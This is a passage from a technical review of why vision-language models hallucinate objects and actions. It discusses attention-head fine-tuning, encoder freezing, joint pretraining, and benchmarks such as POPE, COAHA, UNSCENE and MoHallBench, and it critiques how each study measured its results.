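| None (original model) | 51.8 | 13.3 |
| All weights | 56.3 | 15.6 |
| 30 random heads | 54.4 | 15.7 |
| 30 hallucination heads | 35.0 | 8.7 |

Training more weights did not help here, and training all of them made hallucination slightly worse. Three human judges also rated the targeted version's captions as more accurate (3.78 out of 5 against 3.25) and about equally well written.

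In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) instead looked for heads whose attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words, then kept the 32 whose removal most affected the probability of those words. They trained a small add-on to these heads' weights to prefer human COCO captions to the model's hallucinated captions. On 400 new images, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 37.0% to 26.5%. It fell to 23.0% when they also lowered the scores of object words whenever the selected heads' attention to the image was low.

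The choice of heads mattered. On another 200 pictures, 10.0% of captions contained a hallucinated object after training the selected heads, compared with 40.0% after training random heads in the same layers. But the rate with the same add-on was 26.5% on the first 400 pictures. The gap between 10.0% and 26.5% is too large to be chance, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Much of the improvement comes from writing less. The COCO captions used as good examples are short, and average length fell from 61 words to 30. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. Sandhu and colleagues also compared the methods under fixed limits on length, and their figures allow a rough comparison at similar lengths:

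| Version | Token limit | Average words | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64 | 49.5 | 28.0 |
| Original model | 128 | 84.2 | 51.3 |
| Retrained heads plus lower object scores | 128 | 43.7 | 21.5 |

With both models limited to 128 tokens, the retrained version produces 58% fewer hallucinated captions than the original. The reduction is 23% when the original model's captions are nearly the same length as the retrained version's. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the original model's captions are cut off at the token limit, while the retrained version tends to finish before reaching it. Some reduction in hallucination probably remains after accounting for length, but it is much smaller than 58%.

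### Unfreezing the language model or the encoder

*Beyond Task Performance* (Shukor, Rame and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of frozen and unfrozen systems. Both researchers who wrote *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* also worked on it. The study tested ten open systems modelled on Flamingo, from the OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS families. The standard IDEFICS-9B has a frozen encoder and language model, with about 2 billion trainable weights in the connector. Its developers trained all 9 billion weights for the instruction-tuned version.

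When the prompt contained two text-only examples, 31.4% of the frozen version's captions included a hallucinated object, compared with 18.3% for the fully trained version. Shukor and colleagues concluded that unfreezing the language model helps reduce hallucination. Without the examples, however, the rates were 4.95% for the frozen version and 5.61% for the fully trained one. The frozen version did badly mainly when the prompt included captions without pictures, so full training may have improved the model's handling of such prompts more than its recognition of images. The fully trained version was also trained on instruction data that the frozen one never received.

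Two OpenFlamingo systems show how much hallucination rates can differ while the vision and language components stay frozen. The first 9-billion-parameter version hallucinated objects in 17.4% of its captions, and the second in 7.2%. The second was trained on about twelve times as much multimodal data and used a different language model. This drop is about as large as the one Shukor and colleagues attribute partly to unfreezing.

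Unfreezing can also damage the language model's existing knowledge. In Alayrac and colleagues' experiment with a small Flamingo model, the largest loss was on OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, where the score fell from 42.1 to 33.7. The score on video captions rose from 53.4 to 53.9. This suggests that the model lost more knowledge than ability to describe visual input.

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), on a model that turns text and images into vectors, describes the evidence on unfreezing the vision encoder in multimodal language models as mixed. *Open-Qwen2VL* (2025) reports one of the cleaner tests, using a SigLIP encoder and a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It compares two runs of the same instruction tuning on the same 665,000 examples, one with the encoder frozen and one with it trainable. Training the encoder raised the POPE score from 80.1 to 82.3 but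 lowered the score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions, from 38.0 to 36.1. The average over eight tests barely changed, from 56.0 to 56.3.

The gain on POPE is real but small, and the single score does not separate hallucinations from missed objects. The gain is also about as large as the one Xu and colleagues got by giving LLaVA-1.5 a stronger encoder, so comparing two published systems that differ in both encoder and freezing cannot show which factor caused the improvement.

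*Hallucination at a Glance* (2025) tests the opposite order by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures with small controlled edits, first updating only the vision encoder and then the encoder and the language model together. Updating the encoder alone raised the MMVP score by 4 points. Updating the language model as well added 1.09 points on POPE. The paper attributes this second gain to the language model adapting to the new visual features. That would fit the connection view, but the gain could also come from joint tuning training many more weights.

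The best component to update may depend on the error. Fu and colleagues got the largest gains on most of their visual tasks by fine-tuning the language model. A retrained CLIP encoder reduced LLaVA-1.5's false "yes" answers but barely affected its long captions.

Freezing both parts gives a clearer view of the encoder's contribution. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) trained only a small connector between several frozen encoders and two frozen language models, then tested the systems on POPE and two sets of general questions. SigLIP was the best encoder at matching pictures with text but the weakest in a multimodal system, so caption matching is again a poor guide to how useful an encoder's features are.

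### Learning vision and language together

In all these systems, the language model trained on text long before it trained on images. If the patterns it learned from text are hard to change later, introducing images earlier should help. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) tests this with models that train on a trillion tokens in total. Some train on text and images from the start, and others train on text alone for the first 200 to 800 billion tokens.

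The later the models started training on images, the worse they did on most visual questions. Extra text-only training improved their language scores at first, but the gains had almost stopped by 600 billion tokens. Models that started on images later also trained on fewer of them, which confounds the comparison. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) removed this confound in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* by keeping the number of image-text examples fixed. Training on text alone for the first 25% to 75% of the run still clearly lowered visual scores.

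*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compares the internals of five models that received the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after different amounts of text-only training. Each model had separate feed-forward networks for image tokens, which started from random weights in every run. After longer text-only training, these networks produced weaker outputs, and the text positions paid less attention to the image, especially in the middle and later layers. The paper calls this "vision laziness" and attributes it to language priors that already solve much of the task.

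The result agrees with the slow-changing heads in LLaVA, and the language model was unfrozen here too. But the internal measures only show that the models used the image less. Neither study measured hallucination, and a model could do worse on visual questions because it misses objects rather than invents them.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a system needs a pre-trained encoder. Some recent models do without one. Kimi K3's vision encoder is trained from scratch along with the rest of the model, and other models feed image patches directly into the language model. Because published models differ in data, training stages, computation and architecture, Brown and colleagues trained their own versions on the same data with the same total computation.

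An encoder trained from scratch with the language model did as well on visual questions as a pre-trained one. The version with the new encoder scored 44.4 on average, while a version without an encoder scored 39.0. Giving the language model as many extra weights as the encoder had did not close the gap, which was largest on questions about text and charts. However, higher resolution can hide such a difference. One encoder-free design fell well short of the encoder with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels but matched it when it compressed pictures of 640 by 640 pixels into the same number of tokens.

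In the most relevant test for assembled systems, Brown and colleagues started with a language model already trained on a trillion tokens of text, added either a new encoder or one pre-trained in the style of CLIP, and updated everything together. The new encoder did better, mostly on text, charts and questions that depend on fine visual detail, even though the comparison didn't count the pre-training that the CLIP-style encoder had already received. They suggest that CLIP-style features lack fine detail, and that a language model which already relies on text has to reshape them. If so, some of a pre-trained encoder's weaknesses can persist even when nothing is frozen.

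Updating the language model in these runs did not cause the forgetting that Alayrac and colleagues saw. Brown and colleagues kept the training data 70% plain text, and every version scored within a point of a text-only model on language tests.

Training on images and text together from the start does not eliminate hallucination. Chameleon-30B, one of the first large models trained this way, named an absent object in 38.0% of its captions in Yang and colleagues' tests. The figure was 48.6% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 23.2% for the later LLaVA-1.6-34B, both of which combine separately trained parts. These models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show the effect of joint pre-training. Switching off attention to text in Chameleon's hallucination heads lowered its figure only to 34.8%, and the share of the objects it named that were hallucinated hardly changed, from 12.6% to 12.5%.

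## Whether the same explanations hold for hallucinated actions

A system shown a kitchen with a knife on a chopping board may report that someone is cutting vegetables when nobody is. Each of the three explanations for hallucinated objects can be adapted to this error. The encoder may give the empty kitchen nearly the same features as a kitchen where someone is cooking. The language model may assign a high probability to "cutting" once the text mentions a knife. Or the features may encode that the knife is lying still, but the language model may never have learned to use that information.

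Actions are also harder to identify than objects because one frame is often not enough. A hand on a half-open door could be opening or closing it, and only the order of the frames shows which. Actions also depend on who does what to whom. A dog chasing a boy involves the same objects as a boy chasing a dog. LLaVA-1.5 got some relations wrong even when Jing and colleagues described them correctly in text.

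Most video systems reuse pre-trained image or video encoders, according to the survey *Do Language Models Understand Time?* (2024). An image encoder processes each frame separately. If the connector then averages the features of the frames $x_1$ to $x_T$, a video and its reversal become identical:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_{T+1-t})$$

A system that discards the order of video frames can do no better than chance at telling opening from closing. A connector that keeps the frames in sequence preserves the order, but the language model must still infer the movement by comparing frames. Captions also give it fewer examples of actions than of objects. In *Verb Mirage*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted four to ten times as many nouns as verbs in several common training sets.

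### What the background suggests

In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested how far the setting alone determines the reported action. Their videos show a person doing one action against a background taken from a different one, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. CLIP received the middle frame of each video and chose among 400 action names. Over all backgrounds, it chose the background's action in 15.1% of videos and the person's in 4.3%. With one of the worst backgrounds, taken from videos of people cutting pineapple, CLIP chose "cutting pineapple" 70.4% of the time and never chose what the person was doing.

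Given only five options, CLIP chose the action that matched the background in 53.7% of videos and the person's actual action in 29.3%. InternVL3-8B, a full multimodal model that received several frames, chose the background's action in 48.8% and the person's in 40.3%. The 78-billion-parameter version chose the correct action more often (45.7%), but it still chose the background's action almost as often as the smaller model did (48.4%).

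CLIP has a strong scene bias even without a language model attached. This does not show that multimodal models inherit the bias from their vision encoders, because InternVL3 does not use the CLIP encoder in the test, and CLIP's choices also depend on its text encoder. Giving InternVL3 more frames reduced the background errors. For GPT-4o mini, an instruction to consider only the person reduced them by 4.75%, and automatically written prompts reduced them by up to 9.85%. Changing the prompt does not change the encoder, so some of these errors must arise from how the system uses the visual evidence.

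### An early account from video captions

Ullah and Mohanta (2022), in *Thinking Hallucination for Video Captioning*, studied hallucinated objects and actions together, before most of the systems in this field existed. Their captioning system took features from three pre-trained networks, one for the appearance of frames, one for motion and one for objects. A smaller recurrent network, trained on video captions, wrote the text. They proposed three sources of error:

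- The pre-trained features are inadequate, because the networks learned from different data.
- Fusion, the step that combines the features with each other and with the preceding words, gives one input too much influence. Appearance might drown out motion, or the language prior might drown out both.
- Training causes exposure bias. The captioner learns with correct preceding words but has to continue from its own words, including the wrong ones, when in use.

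To improve the features, the researchers added small networks trained to predict the objects and actions named in the captions. To improve fusion, they added gates that adjust the weight of each input at every word. On their hallucination measure, where lower is better, the basic system scored 10.57. The extra networks alone brought it to 7.90, the gates alone to 7.96, and both together to 7.02. Two training methods designed to reduce exposure bias barely changed the score, to 7.01 and 6.98, so the paper's test gives little support to the third explanation, exposure bias, at least when the test videos resemble the training videos.

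The other two explanations have only moderate support. Combining the remedies improved the score by much less than the sum of their separate improvements, which suggests that they partly correct the same errors. The extra networks also learned to predict caption words that were extracted in the same way as the words the measure checks. The paper reports only the combined score for these comparisons, so its hypothesis that poor motion features cause action hallucinations in particular remains untested.

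The measure is called COAHA (caption object and action hallucination assessment):

$$\text{COAHA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{h \in H_O} d_h + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{a \in H_A} d_a$$

$H_O$ and $H_A$ are the hallucinated objects and actions in the caption, and $T$ is the average length of the video's reference captions. The distance $d$ is a false word's average distance in meaning from the objects or actions named in the references. Suppose the references average 10 words and the caption contains one false object at distance 0.6 and one false action at distance 0.5. The score is 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. The published scores seem to be multiplied by 100, which would make this one 11.

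For a video of a man riding a motorcycle, COAHA gives "a man is riding a car" a score of 5.10, "a man is riding a horse" 8.12 and "a man is eating a motorcycle" 10.4. Unlike CHAIR, COAHA covers actions and needs no object labels, but it treats any action missing from the reference captions as false. Its distances come from word embeddings, which place words with similar uses close together, so confusing "opening" with "closing" may add little to the score even though it reverses the event. Because COAHA averages distances, a near-synonym of "motorcycle" can also receive a sizeable penalty for being far from "man" and "road". The published definition mistakenly calls $d$ a distance but computes it as a cosine similarity. Taken literally, the formula would give the closest words the largest penalties, whereas the example scores behave like distances.

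### Asking about verbs

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, tests verbs roughly as POPE tests objects. Its main source is HICO, a set of 47,000 photographs labelled with 600 combinations of 117 verbs and 80 objects. Some questions change the verb and keep the object. If a photograph shows someone holding a cup, the system may have to say whether someone is washing a cup. Other questions leave out the object ("Is someone eating something?"), and a multiple-choice version offers one correct verb and three false ones.

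About a third of the yes-or-no questions have the answer yes. When the question named the object, LLaVA-1.5 said yes to about 71% of absent verbs and no to 3% of present ones. Molmo-7B said yes to 60% of absent verbs, Qwen2-VL-7B to 34%, and MiniCPM, the best of the seven open models, to 21%. These rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. For comparison, LLaVA-1.5 said yes to about 35% of absent objects on POPE's adversarial split.

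Wang and colleagues illustrate the gap with F1 scores of 82 to 88 for objects and 61 to 74 for verbs. These figures exaggerate the gap because a smaller share of the correct answers are yes on the verb questions. A system that always answers yes has an F1 of 67 on POPE, but only about 50 on the verb questions. Some verbs also can't be determined from a photograph, since a hand on a cup may be picking it up or putting it down.

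They conclude that models rely heavily on the named object, because multiple-choice accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points when the question left it out. This is thin evidence, since the drop is small and the object is a legitimate clue. It is more telling that models tended to accept common verbs that were absent and reject rare verbs that were present, as one would expect from a prior.

LLaVA-1.5 nevertheless had usable evidence about many of these verbs. Wang and colleagues ranked pictures containing the same object by the probability LLaVA gave to "yes". The ranking's mean average precision, which is high when pictures that show the action rank above those that don't, was 68.4, compared with 60.5 for a CLIP model fine-tuned on HICO. That CLIP model is not the frozen encoder inside LLaVA, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder. But LLaVA's ranking had to come from its own visual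 features. Because the ranking was much better than LLaVA's yes-or-no answers suggest, much of the error lies in how readily it answers yes.

Tests of existing remedies support this interpretation. The two middle columns of the table below are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 for questions that name the object.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Absent verbs affirmed, per 100 | Present verbs missed, per 100 | Multiple choice (%) |
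|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 3 | 57.4 |
| OPERA (penalises over-reliance on a few earlier tokens) | 86 | under 1 | 57.3 |
| VCD (contrastive decoding with a distorted picture) | 71 | 2 | 54.3 |
| HaloQuest (fine-tuning on hallucination examples) | 35 | 19 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 60,000 action examples | 17 | 31 | 61.7 |

Wang and colleagues say that existing methods do not effectively address verb hallucination. Fine-tuning on HaloQuest halved the false "yes" answers but lowered the multiple-choice score, so the model had mostly learned to answer "no" more often. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on action data, which shifted its answers further toward "no" and made it modestly better at choosing the right verb. That improvement was larger, from 51.0% to 60.8%, when the questions did not name the object.

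The paper attributes VCD's failure to language priors. VCD left Qwen-VL's output probabilities unchanged on 18,600 of 20,000 questions, which could happen if the images had little effect on the output. But adding heavy noise to the images lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy from 79.2% to 66.6%, so the images did affect its answers. LLaVA-1.5 also gave more attention to the image when it wrongly affirmed a verb. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the text overrides the image, though the measurement covers only the last layer.

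### Behaviour in image sequences

*Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (You, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines invented actions across several pictures. In one example, a system reports someone washing a bowl that is just sitting on a table. The paper proposes two causes, prior associations and a "snowball effect" in which one wrong action leads to more.

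For the associations, they had LLaVA-OneVision describe image sequences and measured how often two behaviours $a$ and $b$ appear in the same captions:

$$\frac{|C(a) \cap C(b)|}{|C(a)| + |C(b)|}$$

$C(a)$ is the set of captions that mention $a$. Summed over pairs of behaviours, the score was mostly between 0.05 and 0.15 for captions without invented behaviour and above 0.4 for captions with it. Invented actions therefore tend to be ones that captions often mention alongside the real ones. The score does not show where the association is stored, because either the language model or an encoder trained on captions could have learned it.

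To study the snowball effect, You and colleagues blurred or partly covered one tenth of each sequence at a time. Damaging the first tenth increased hallucinated behaviour most, and damaging the last had a negligible effect. They infer that early mistakes lead to later ones. But systems of this type read all the frames before writing a word, so early frames could carry more weight whether or not the system has already written a wrong action. A test of the snowball effect would change the first action in the text and leave the frames unchanged, much as Rohrbach and colleagues did when they blocked hallucinated objects. The reported sizes are also hard to interpret because the paper attributes 76.7% of the effect to the first frames and 42% to the middle ones, which add up to more than 100%.

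Their remedy, SHE, looks for behaviours whose text vectors match no part of the images well, then removes the corresponding direction from the visual features. On Mementos, a set of image sequences, Qwen2.5-VL scored 35.9 on the paper's measure of hallucinated behaviour with SHE and 38.9 with OPERA, the best of three other remedies. The main comparison does not include the unmodified model. These scores are for the whole system, so they do not separate the encoder's share of the errors from the language model's.

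### Videos that separate action from scene

If a scene usually predicts the action, a correct answer is weak evidence that the system saw the movement. In *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called UNSCENE from 719 videos of actions in unlikely places, such as boxing in a library, and 601 videos of empty scenes. Existing systems reported someone skiing on an empty snowy mountain. In the yes-or-no part of the benchmark, a system scores only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly, so guessing gives 25%.

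| System | Empty scenes, action (%) | Unusual scenes, action (%) | Unusual scenes, place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2 | 30.8 | 42.0 | 51.0 |
| ST-LLM | 24.8 | 44.4 | 36.3 |
| MASH-VLM | 54.9 | 38.4 | 80.3 |

MASH-VLM applies CLIP to single frames. Inside the language model, it stops tokens that summarise the scene from exchanging information directly with tokens that summarise change over time, and it places both kinds at a similar distance from the text. These changes raised the average score from 42.1% to 57.9%, so processing after the encoder matters. MASH-VLM got much better at naming the place and at recognising that nothing was happening. But the changes did not solve the problem they were designed for, as it identified actions in unusual places less well than two older systems.

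Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, built a larger test with 11,306 clips and ten open models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured the strength of an association in two ways. One is $P(v \mid o)$, the share of actions with an object $o$ that use the verb $v$. The other is pointwise mutual information, which compares that share with how common the verb is overall:

$$\text{PMI}(o,v) = \log\frac{P(v \mid o)}{P(v)}$$

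Suppose cutting makes up 40% of the actions people perform with knives but 2% of all actions. Its ratio is 20, so the PMI is high. If holding also makes up 40% of actions with knives but 30% of all actions, its ratio is only 1.3.

Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 57.3% of questions about absent actions that were rare for the object, but only 22.9% of those about the most frequent actions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell from 66.2% to 48.6% as absent actions became more typical of the scene, and from 40.8% to 18.4% as they became more usual just before or after another action in the video. Among actions that were frequent for an object, though, the model did best on those with high PMI (67.3%) and much worse on those with medium or low PMI (21.9% and 30.3%). When it sees a knife, it might therefore hallucinate "holding" more readily than "cutting". Chen and colleagues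 suggest that an action specific to its object needs stronger visual confirmation. Another possibility is that picking something up is brief and inconspicuous, so both the model and the human annotators can get it wrong.

The most striking errors concern how actions end. Chen and colleagues cut off videos of dives before the diver reached the water and asked whether the video showed the diver entering it. Qwen3-VL was right 80.4% of the time when it saw only the first 10% of the dive, 27.6% at 30%, and only 0.5% at 70%. Models did not always make the same error when they described videos freely. Tarsier2-7B, a model built for describing videos, was right on just 30.1% of the yes-or-no questions about cut-off actions, but it added the missing ending in only 5.7% of its descriptions of them. InternVL3-8B added it in 66.2% of its descriptions.

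These errors could come from a language model that fills in the usual sequence of events, or from an encoder that gives a falling diver features close to those of a diver entering the water. MoHallBench reports only whole-system scores, which can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

### Following motion through the parts

Experiments that examine a model's components separately use simpler tasks, mainly identifying the direction of a movement or the order of events, and do not count hallucinated actions in ordinary video. They are still relevant, because a model that cannot tell a video from the same video played backwards may report that a door is opening when it is closing.

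Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Reasoning Transfer from Text to Video*, built short artificial videos, for example by joining clips of a person, a cat and a flower in different orders. Small classifiers trained on the connector's output identified the order or change with more than 90% accuracy in most cases, while two full systems stayed below about 70%. The systems' language models also failed many of the questions when given written captions of the frames instead of the video. Models with over 70 billion weights did much better with the same captions, so the captions contained the answers.

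Training one system on text-only questions about time raised its score on a video benchmark by 5.3 points. This is good evidence of a weakness in the language model. The weakness is not a prior, because the model loses track of the order of events even when nothing in the text favours a wrong order.

Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, found a fault in the connector. They tested whether models could tell if a video runs forward or backward. A classifier trained on the frozen features of InternVideo2, an encoder that processes frames together, was right 81.1% of the time. The published system built on the InternVideo2 family uses a Q-Former as its connector and scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, even after training on the task. They then kept the encoder frozen and compared connectors. Accuracy stayed near chance with a Q-Former but reached 95.1% with a two-layer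 connector that kept every time step, above the human score of 89.2%.

Compressing time in the connector made the most difference when the connector passed on few tokens. With 256 visual tokens, keeping all the time steps gave 92.0%, while merging them gave 78.8%. The encoder's training also mattered. After a further stage of CLIP-style training with text, the classifier's accuracy on InternVideo2's features fell from 81.1% to 49.5%.

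Han and colleagues also report that encoders for single frames fail at this task, with accuracies of 49.5% to 50.7%. This is largely because their classifier takes a weighted average of all the feature vectors, which, according to the published formula, does not depend on their order. DINOv2 processes each frame alone, so a video and its reversal give the same average and the score had to be 50%. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) kept the features in order and found accuracies of 73.1% for an encoder that combines frames in pairs, 71.3% after the connector, and 53.0% in the last layer of the language model. The system also described reversed videos as if they ran forward.

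In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in LLaVA-Video-7B. They showed the model a simple shape moving left, right, up or down and trained linear probes at each stage.

| Where the direction was read | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 99.8 |
| Connector output | 96.5 |
| Language model, position that produces the answer | 95.3 |
| System's own answer | 27.6 |

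Random guessing would score 25%. In this case the language model retained the direction but failed to connect it with the right option. Too little relevant training is a likely reason, since Lee and colleagues estimate that at most 0.91% of the examples in LLaVA-Video's main training set depend on direction.

They then trained the connector and a small add-on to the language model on 100,000 artificial videos, keeping the encoder frozen. Accuracy on new videos of the same kind rose to 99.7%, so the encoder had not been the obstacle. On videos of cut-out photographs of objects moving across real backgrounds, the model's answers were again less accurate than a probe's, by 12.1 points. The direction of movement was represented in the same way in these videos, but more weakly. Adding a training objective that made the connector's output predict the movement between neighbouring frames narrowed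 this gap. It also raised accuracy on real videos by 21.4 points over the original model, although the training had used no real videos.
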